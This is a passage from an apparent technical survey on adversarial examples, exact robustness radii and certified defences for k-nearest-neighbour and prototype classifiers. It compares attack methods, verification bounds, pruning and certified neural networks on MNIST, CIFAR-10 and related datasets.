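All the methods so far decide in advance which sets of neighbours to try. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) proposed an algorithm, GeoAdEx, that starts from the cell containing z and works outwards. Adjacent order-k cells share a flat face, called a facet, and crossing it replaces one of the k neighbours with another point. GeoAdEx keeps a list of the facets it has found, sorted by their distance from z. It repeatedly removes the nearest facet, enters the cell behind it, and adds that cell's facets to the list. When the nearest facet leads to a cell with another label, the distance from z to that facet is ε*.

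In the worked example, z starts in the cell of a₁, a₂ and b₁. Crossing the nearest facet, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.014, replaces b₁ with b₂ and leads to another cell with label A. The next-nearest facet, at distance 0.20, belongs to the first cell. Crossing it replaces a₂ with b₂ and leads to the cell of a₁, b₁ and b₂, which has label B. The search ends there, without entering any cell with label B.

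The answer is exact because the search removes facets from the list in order of distance, so no closer facet leads to another label. If the search stops early, the distance of the last facet removed is still a lower bound on ε*, and the distance of the closest facet found so far that leads to another label is an upper bound. In the worst case, the search still has to visit every cell.

Finding the facets is slow because each cell has up to k(n − k) possible swaps, and checking each one means solving a small optimisation problem. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that a point can enter the set only if its ordinary Voronoi cell shares a face with the cell of at least one point already in the set. With many features, this excludes few points because almost all cells are neighbours. The practical version therefore considers only the m training points nearest to each member of the set. In the main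 experiments, m was 20 and the search stopped after 100 seconds per input.

This shortcut can miss cells, so the practical version no longer gives a lower bound or guarantees an optimal result. The perturbations it finds still change the label, because it uses all the constraints when it measures the distance to a cell with another label.

The experiments compared the practical version with the attacks by Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Sitawarin and Wagner on seven datasets. Relative to the best of these attacks on each dataset, GeoAdEx reduced the mean ℓ2 perturbation by an average of 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. For k = 3, the reductions ranged from 0.6% to 25%. For k = 7, Sitawarin and Wagner's attack was better on three datasets, but by about 2% at most, which is within the margin of error.

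GeoAdEx did best when the classes overlapped, because small cells with another label then often lie close to the input and the other attacks miss them. On a synthetic dataset with two overlapping classes, the mean perturbation for k = 7 was 0.043 with GeoAdEx and 0.157 with the greedy method of Wang and colleagues. A greedy upper bound can therefore be more than three times too large, which may explain part of the wide gap on MNIST.

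GeoAdEx sometimes ran about ten times as long as the second-best attack. With only about a second per input, at least one other attack found smaller perturbations than GeoAdEx on two of the three datasets tested this way. With more time, GeoAdEx kept improving, while the others mostly did not.

### Following a gradient

Many attacks on neural networks change the input in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that most improves some objective. A k-NN vote has no useful gradient, because a small change to the input usually leaves the vote exactly as it was. Sitawarin and Wagner replace the vote with a smoother objective:

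Σᵢ max{wᵢ(‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖².

The sum runs over a small group of training points, half with the predicted label and half with another label. The threshold η is the distance from the perturbed input to its k-th nearest neighbour. The weight wᵢ is 1 for points with the other label, which adds a penalty if they are farther than η, and −1 for points with the predicted label, which adds a penalty if they are closer than η. The small constant Δ avoids ties, and c controls how much the size of the perturbation counts. As the input moves, the attack regularly updates the threshold and the group of training points. It also restarts from several nearby training points with other labels and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the real classifier's prediction.

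The timing experiment described earlier, on the digits 3 and 5, also compared this attack with Yang and colleagues' method:

| k | Method | Mean ℓ2 perturbation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| | Limited cell search | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| | Gradient attack | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Limited cell search | 2.986 | 11 hours |
| | Gradient attack | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
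| 5 | Limited cell search | 3.247 | 44 hours |
| | Gradient attack | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

For k = 1, where the exact answer is known, the limited search found the optimum, and the gradient attack's mean perturbation was 11% too large. For k = 3 and k = 5, the gradient attack found smaller perturbations than the limited search and took less than 1% of the time. The exact values for these k are not known, so it is unclear how far either method was from the optimum.

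The gradient attack also works when the classifier compares neural-network features, where the constraints are not linear in the pixels. It provides no lower bound. Sitawarin and Wagner use it only for ℓ2 perturbations because gradient methods are generally poor at finding the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation.

### Tracking ranges of distances

A verifier can also fix a radius r and try to prove that no perturbation up to that size changes the vote. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella do this for k-NN with abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that computes with sets of possible values instead of single numbers. In its simplest form, each feature becomes an interval, and so does the distance to each training point. If the predicted label wins the vote for all distances in these intervals, the prediction is robust up to r. If the intervals overlap too much to establish this, the result is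 inconclusive.

For the 3-NN example with ℓ∞ perturbations, the label stays A if at least one B point is always farther away than both A points. With r = 0.05, the squared distance is at most 0.305 to a₂ and at least 0.325 to b₁, so the proof succeeds. With r = 0.1, the upper bound for a₂ is 0.37 and the lower bound for b₁ is 0.26, so the proof fails. The largest radius that plain intervals can certify is about 0.058, although ε* is 0.20.

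Plain intervals lose so much because they treat the distances as independent. The distance to a₂ is largest when the second feature falls and the distance to b₁ is smallest when it rises, so no single input produces both extremes. The bisector bounds compare the two distances at the same input, so they avoid this loss and certify the full 0.20 here. Representations that record how the distances depend on each other can also reduce the loss, but they take more computation.

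## What exact radii have shown about attacks, defences and models

Researchers can check other methods against exact radii. For 1-NN, these checks have shown that earlier attacks often found perturbations more than twice as large as necessary, and that one published guarantee covered only about half of the images it could have. Researchers can also use exact radii to test whether a defence works, and the result doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack.

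### How attacks miss the smallest perturbation

The simplest attack moves the input in a straight line towards a point with a different label until the input's label changes. In the worked example, where z is (0.2, 0.3), moving towards b₁ changes the label at δ = (0.279, 0.093), and moving towards b₂ changes it at δ = (0.2, 0.25). The smaller change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.25, a quarter more than the true radius of 0.20. It is larger than necessary because the line to b₂ fixes the ratio between the two features' changes. When the first feature has risen by the required 0.2, the second has risen by 0.25, although 0.2 would have been enough.

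Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier paper assumed that the smallest perturbation always lies on such a line, and they show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a red point is at (0, 0), a blue one at (0, 0.02) and z at (1, 0.009). The bisector is at a height of 0.01, so raising the second feature by 0.001 reaches it. But the line from z to the blue point runs almost parallel to the bisector. A straight-line attack has to go one eleventh of the way to the blue point, which changes the first feature by 0.091, or 91 times as much as necessary.

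Another attack replaces the classifier with a smooth substitute. Each training point adds a weight to its label's total, and the weight falls with distance, for example e⁻ˢ for a squared distance of s. The totals change gradually as the input moves, so a standard gradient attack can use them. But the attack then targets the substitute's boundary, which differs from that of the 1-NN classifier. At the best perturbed input in the worked example, (0.4, 0.5), b₂ ties with both A points for nearest. The substitute still gives A the higher total, 1.756 to 1.730, because b₁ is farther away.

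A black-box attack uses only the predicted labels. It picks a direction, finds by bisection how far the input has to move before the label changes, and then adjusts the direction to shorten this distance. The attack works for any classifier, but it can miss the shortest perturbation. For ℓ2 perturbations in the worked example, moving in the direction (0.26, 0.13) reaches label B after a distance of 0.291. The input has to move farther in all slightly different directions, so a search that starts nearby stops there and doesn't find the perturbation of length 0.283 that leads to b₂.

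### How large the gaps are

Yang and colleagues compared these attacks with the exact method on their nine two-label datasets. The table gives the mean ℓ∞ size of the perturbations that each method found for 100 correctly classified test inputs:

| Dataset | Exact | Straight line | Black-box | Smooth substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| austr. | 0.151 | 0.442 | 0.336 | 0.379 |
| cancer | 0.137 | 0.223 | 0.364 | 0.358 |
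| covtype | 0.066 | 0.130 | 0.199 | 0.246 |
| diabetes | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.165 |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 versus 6 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.187 |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 versus 5 | 0.075 | 0.187 | 0.244 | 0.259 |
| fourclass | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| halfmoon | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 0.070 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.262 |

On fourclass and halfmoon, which have only two features, the best of the three attacks gave a mean radius about 20% above the exact mean. On the other datasets, its mean radius was between 1.6 and 2.8 times the exact mean. One possible reason is that an attack can go wrong in more directions when there are more features.

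Solving the programs for only the 50 nearest other-label points gave a mean radius within 5% of the exact mean on every dataset. The other attacks therefore did badly mainly because they handled nearby points poorly, and overlooking distant points mattered much less.

These errors can also change which of two classifiers looks more robust. Yang and colleagues ran the same black-box attack on decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. They could compute exact radii for these too, because each leaf of a tree corresponds to one box-shaped region. On MNIST 1 versus 7, where both classifiers label 97.5% of test images correctly, the black-box attack needed a mean perturbation of 0.251 for 1-NN and 0.171 for the tree. The exact means are 0.070 and 0.123, so the tree is more robust. The black-box attack gave the wrong order on four of the nine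 datasets.

For ℓ2 perturbations, Wang and colleagues tested similar attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each of two full datasets, with ten labels and all 784 pixels:

| Method | Mean size, MNIST | Mean size, Fashion-MNIST | Time, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 s |
| Smooth substitute | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 s |
| Straight line, best of ten targets | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 s |
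| Straight line, one target | 1.851 | 1.446 | 145 s |
| Towards the average image of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 s |

The gaps are smaller here. On MNIST, the substitute attack's mean was 8% above the exact mean, and the straight-line attack's was 24% above it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the substitute attack did worse than the straight-line attack on eight of nine datasets. The two comparisons differ in norm, features and implementation, so they do not show which attack is better in general. Trying ten straight lines took almost three times as long as computing the exact answer.

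### Loose lower bounds

A weak attack makes a classifier look too robust, and a weak lower bound makes it look too fragile. To compare classifiers, researchers often fix a perturbation size ε and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to size ε. The certified accuracy is the share for which a method can prove this. The robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the share of inputs that withstand a particular attack.

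Voráček and Hein re-examined an MNIST prototype classifier that another research group had published in 2020. That group had certified 34.4% of test images against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58, using half the gap between the distances to the nearest prototypes. The classifier's exact robust accuracy at this size is 67.1%, so almost half of the robust images had received no certificate.

The difference is large enough to reverse a comparison with neural networks. Voráček and Hein list five networks whose certified accuracies at the same ℓ2 size range from 44.5% to 62.8%. The prototype classifier seems worse than all five if we use 34.4%, but better if we use 67.1%.

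Bounds from bisectors are much closer to the exact radii. Voráček and Hein used quick bounds to certify 67% of MNIST test images in under two seconds for their own prototype classifier, whose exact robust accuracy was 73%.

Bounds based on the distance gap are still in use. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) presents a 1-NN classifier whose learned distance varies from one part of the input space to another. It proves that the prediction stays the same as long as

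2κ‖δ‖₂ < (distance to the nearest other-label point) − (distance to the nearest predicted-label point),

where κ limits how fast the learned distances can change as the input moves. For ordinary Euclidean distance κ is 1, and this is the same bound that gave 34.4%. Distances that vary in this way do not generally have flat bisectors, so the exact method can't tell us how loose the bound is.

### Adversarial pruning

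The boundary of a 1-NN classifier runs close to training points wherever two points with different labels are close together. Yang and colleagues therefore propose adversarial pruning, which removes training points until any two with different labels are at least 2r apart, for some chosen r. It removes as few points as possible to keep the classifier accurate.

Finding the fewest points to remove is a graph problem in which two training points are connected if they have different labels and are too close together. At least one point in each connected pair must be removed, and the smallest set that does this is called a minimum vertex cover. With two labels, a standard matching algorithm finds it in time proportional to m√n, where m is the number of connections. With three or more labels the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

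For example, take points on a line, with label A at 0.1 and 0.4 and label B at 0.5 and 0.55, and let r be 0.1. The A point at 0.4 is too close to both B points, so it is removed, since keeping it would mean removing both of them. The boundary then moves from 0.45 to 0.3. The radius rises from 0.05 to 0.20 for an input at 0.5 but falls from 0.25 to 0.10 for an input at 0.2, and an input at 0.4 now gets label B.

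Yang and colleagues justify pruning by asking which classifier would be best if we knew the whole distribution of the data. They measure a classifier by the probability that a new input gets the right label and has a radius of at least r. They prove that the best classifier is built from regions, one for each label, that are at least 2r apart and together contain as much correctly labelled data as possible. Pruning applies the same rule to the training set by keeping as many points as possible while ensuring that points with different labels are at least 2r apart.

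Pruning the training set until points from different classes are at least 2r apart doesn't guarantee a radius of r for every input, since a test input can lie in the gap between the classes. If pruning, classifier and perturbation all use Euclidean distance, each remaining training point has a radius of at least r. Yang and colleagues pruned by ℓ∞ distance but classified by Euclidean distance, and in that case a remaining training point can have an ℓ∞ radius below r. For example, two points from different classes that differ by 0.6 in one feature and 0.3 in another are far enough apart for r = 0.3, but the ℓ∞ radius at each is only 0.25.

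In the experiments, pruning with r = 0.3 had these effects on 1-NN:

| Dataset | Training points removed | Mean radius before | Mean radius after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| austr. | 7% | 0.151 | 0.249 | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| cancer | 2% | 0.137 | 0.193 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| covtype | 29% | 0.066 | 0.289 | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| diabetes | 33% | 0.035 | 0.164 | 69.5% | 66.0% |
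| Fashion-MNIST 0 versus 6 | 39% | 0.029 | 0.075 | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 versus 5 | 13% | 0.075 | 0.089 | 100% | 98.0% |
| fourclass | 32% | 0.090 | 0.278 | 100% | 75.0% |
| halfmoon | 43% | 0.058 | 0.161 | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 14% | 0.070 | 0.097 | 97.5% | 96.5% |

The mean radius rose on all nine datasets, by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7, but accuracy fell on seven of them. On covtype, the radius more than quadrupled while accuracy fell by four percentage points, or eight of the 200 test inputs. On fourclass, a quarter of the test inputs became misclassified.

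Some of the largest gains are less impressive than they look. On diabetes, the pruned 1-NN classifier got 66.0% right, the same as a 3-NN classifier trained on data pruned with r = 0.5 that predicted the same label for every input. A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust. The mean radius also covers only correctly classified inputs, so it can rise just because pruning makes the classifier get difficult inputs wrong, which removes them from the average.

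The best value of r depends on the data. On halfmoon, r = 0.1 raised the mean radius from 0.058 to 0.151 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, so raising r to 0.3 added errors but little further benefit. With r = 0.5, pruning left three datasets so unbalanced that the results were meaningless, and accuracy on MNIST 1 versus 7 fell to 81.0%.

An earlier pruning method for 1-NN, which keeps some additional points whose labels are clear, gave the same mean radius as adversarial pruning on four datasets and a smaller one on the other five. The pruned training sets also helped other classifiers. For decision trees, the exact mean radius rose by a factor of 1.2 to 4.5.

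Exact radii are especially useful for judging defences, because a defence can make an attack fail without making the classifier more robust. Voráček and Hein note that many neural-network defences that had seemed promising were later broken by stronger attacks. Stronger attacks can't lower the radii in the table, since no attack can find smaller adversarial perturbations than the exact method.

### Adversarial training

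The usual defence for neural networks is adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs to the training data with their original labels. Yang and colleagues tried it on 1-NN by attacking every training point once and adding the resulting inputs that were within 0.3 of the original. The mean radius fell by 7% to 39% on eight of the nine datasets and rose by 5% on halfmoon.

For example, suppose there is an A point at 0.4 and a B point at 0.5, with the boundary at 0.45. The smallest successful attack on the A point ends just past the boundary, say at 0.451, and the attack on the B point ends at 0.449. Adding both to the training set with their original labels puts an A point on B's side of the boundary and a B point on A's side. An input at 0.3 used to have a radius of 0.15. The new B point creates a boundary midway between 0.4 and 0.449, which reduces the radius to about 0.12.

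Adding adversarial examples to the training set changes a 1-NN classifier's predictions only in the new points' own cells, whereas a neural network adjusts its whole boundary to fit them. Adversarial training therefore puts differently labelled points next to each other in a 1-NN classifier, while pruning separates such points.

### Comparisons on MNIST from 2019 and 2022

The ranking of 1-NN, learned prototypes and neural networks on MNIST depends on the perturbation norm. Voráček and Hein report the following results for ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58. The results for the networks are ranges because only their certified accuracy and their accuracy under attack are known.

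| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 size 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Their 4,000 prototypes | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| Prototypes from 2020 | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 47.3% |
| GloRob network | 97.0% | 62.8% to 81.9% |
| OrthConv network | 98.1% | 61.0% to 75.5% |
| LocLip network | 96.3% | 55.8% to 78.2% |
| BCP network | 92.4% | 47.9% to 64.7% |
| CAP network | 88.1% | 44.5% to 67.9% |

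The prototypes have a higher proven robust accuracy than any of the networks. They are more robust at this size than BCP and CAP, whose robust accuracy is at most 64.7% and 67.9%. The other three networks might be more robust than the prototypes, because their upper limits are above 73.0%.

The prototypes also did far better than 1-NN, although both use the same rule and 1-NN stores 15 times as many points. Voráček and Hein trained the prototypes to increase the bounds, but capped each training image's contribution so that a few very robust images could not make up for many fragile ones.

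Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, reached a robust accuracy of 81.8% against perturbations of ℓ2 size 1.5, compared with 75.5% for the prototypes. But its guarantees are only statistical, and the same smoothed network could certify nothing at size 2, where the prototypes still reached 56.1%.

#### Two results for 1-NN at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1

In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network, apparently one trained without any defence. If an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1, 1-NN got 27.06% of MNIST images wrong. The network got 81.68% wrong under attack, and a verifier could not prove it robust on any image. Without perturbations, the network had the lower error, 1.07% compared with 3.41% for 1-NN. Wang and colleagues say they do not consider 1-NN the better model.

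An error of 27.06% means a robust accuracy of 72.94%. In 2022, Voráček and Hein reported a certified accuracy of 78.3% for 1-NN at the same size. A certified accuracy should not exceed the exact robust accuracy, so the two papers must have measured different things.

One known difference is that only Voráček and Hein used box constraints, which matter on MNIST because many pixels are completely black and cannot get any darker. The classifiers' accuracies on unperturbed images also differed, at 96.9% in 2022 and 96.59% in 2019, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. The box constraints are the most likely explanation, though neither paper tests this. The later figure is also a lower bound with no matching upper bound, so the true difference could be larger.

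#### All three norms at once

A Euclidean prototype classifier has an exact radius in each norm, so Voráček and Hein could count the images that are robust in all three. They used sizes of 1 for ℓ1, 0.3 for ℓ2 and 0.1 for ℓ∞:

| Classifier | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their 4,000 prototypes | 96.2% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Prototypes from 2020 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
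| 1-NN | at least 95.0% | 93.6% | at least 78.3% | at least 78.3% |
| MMR-Universal network | 79.2% to 93.6% | 89.6% to 93.8% | 87.6% | 79.2% to 87.6% |

MMR-Universal is a network trained for guarantees in several norms. It did better than the prototypes for ℓ∞ alone, but its proven accuracy for all three norms was more than six points lower.

For larger ℓ∞ perturbations, neural networks were already well ahead of prototype classifiers in 2022. In Voráček and Hein's comparison, the best network had a certified accuracy of 93.1% at a perturbation size of 0.3, compared with 80.8% for the best prototype classifier. That classifier relied on ℓ∞ distance, for which computing the exact radius is NP-hard.

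### Certified networks in 2025 and 2026

Networks have since become much easier to certify against ℓ∞ perturbations than the one in the 2019 comparison, because researchers now train them for it. The basic technique, interval bound propagation, tracks intervals of possible values, as the k-NN verifier in the previous section does, but through every unit of a network, layer by layer. For example, suppose the output is 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum then lies between −2 and 2, and the ReLU output and the final output both lie between 0 and 2, which proves that the final output is never negative.

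Certified training includes the worst case within these intervals in the training objective. The intervals are usually far too wide, so training on them alone reduces accuracy. Most recent methods therefore combine them with ordinary adversarial training, then check the finished network with a slower, more precise verifier.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the leading methods under equal conditions and published the results at a machine-learning conference in 2025. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, improved on several results by training each network to imitate the internal features of another, adversarially trained network. The table gives the best certified accuracy from Mao and colleagues for MNIST and De Palma's results for the other datasets:

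| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.6% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% | 36.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 18.4% |

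The MNIST comparisons for ℓ∞ are therefore out of date. At a perturbation size of 0.1, a network now has a certified accuracy of 98.5%, compared with 85.8% for the prototypes and at least 78.3% for 1-NN. The exact method has also lost most of its advantage here, since the network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The exact method still gives a separate radius for each image, whereas these figures are for a single perturbation size.

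Further progress on MNIST may be difficult. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the certified accuracy is less than one point above that of the best network of 2022. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that several methods reach almost the same results at this size when their settings are carefully tuned, and concludes that training with interval bounds has probably reached its limit there. Certified accuracy is still rising on harder datasets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports higher certified accuracy on several benchmarks by training a network to imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained one. This worked up to 5.4 points better than imitating its features.

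Networks without certified training remain almost impossible to verify. Mao and colleagues trained an MNIST network adversarially, and 98.97% of its predictions withstood attacks of size 0.1, but a verifier they ran for 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten test images. On CIFAR-10, 73.3% of the predictions of De Palma's adversarially trained network withstood attacks of size 2/255, but a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The true robust accuracy of such networks could lie anywhere between the share of predictions certified and the share that withstood attacks.

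All these newer results are for ℓ∞ perturbations, so they do not show whether networks have also overtaken prototypes for ℓ2, where prototypes had the best deterministic guarantees on MNIST in 2022.

### Photographs and other complex images

The success of 1-NN on MNIST doesn't carry over to more varied images. Even on Fashion-MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that 1-NN got 23.47% of unperturbed images wrong, and 78.25% if an attacker could change each pixel by 0.1. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein measured these results for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2/255:

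| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 35.7% | at least 22.5% |
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 49.2% | 32.7% |
| Prototypes from 2020 | 48.6% | 35.2% |

Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, so these classifiers would stay below 50% even if no perturbation could change their predictions. Better verification therefore cannot close the gap with De Palma's network, which has a certified accuracy of 64.4% at the same perturbation size. Voráček and Hein attribute the low accuracy to Euclidean distance between pixels, a poor measure of image similarity, which is why they also built their classifier on neural-network features.
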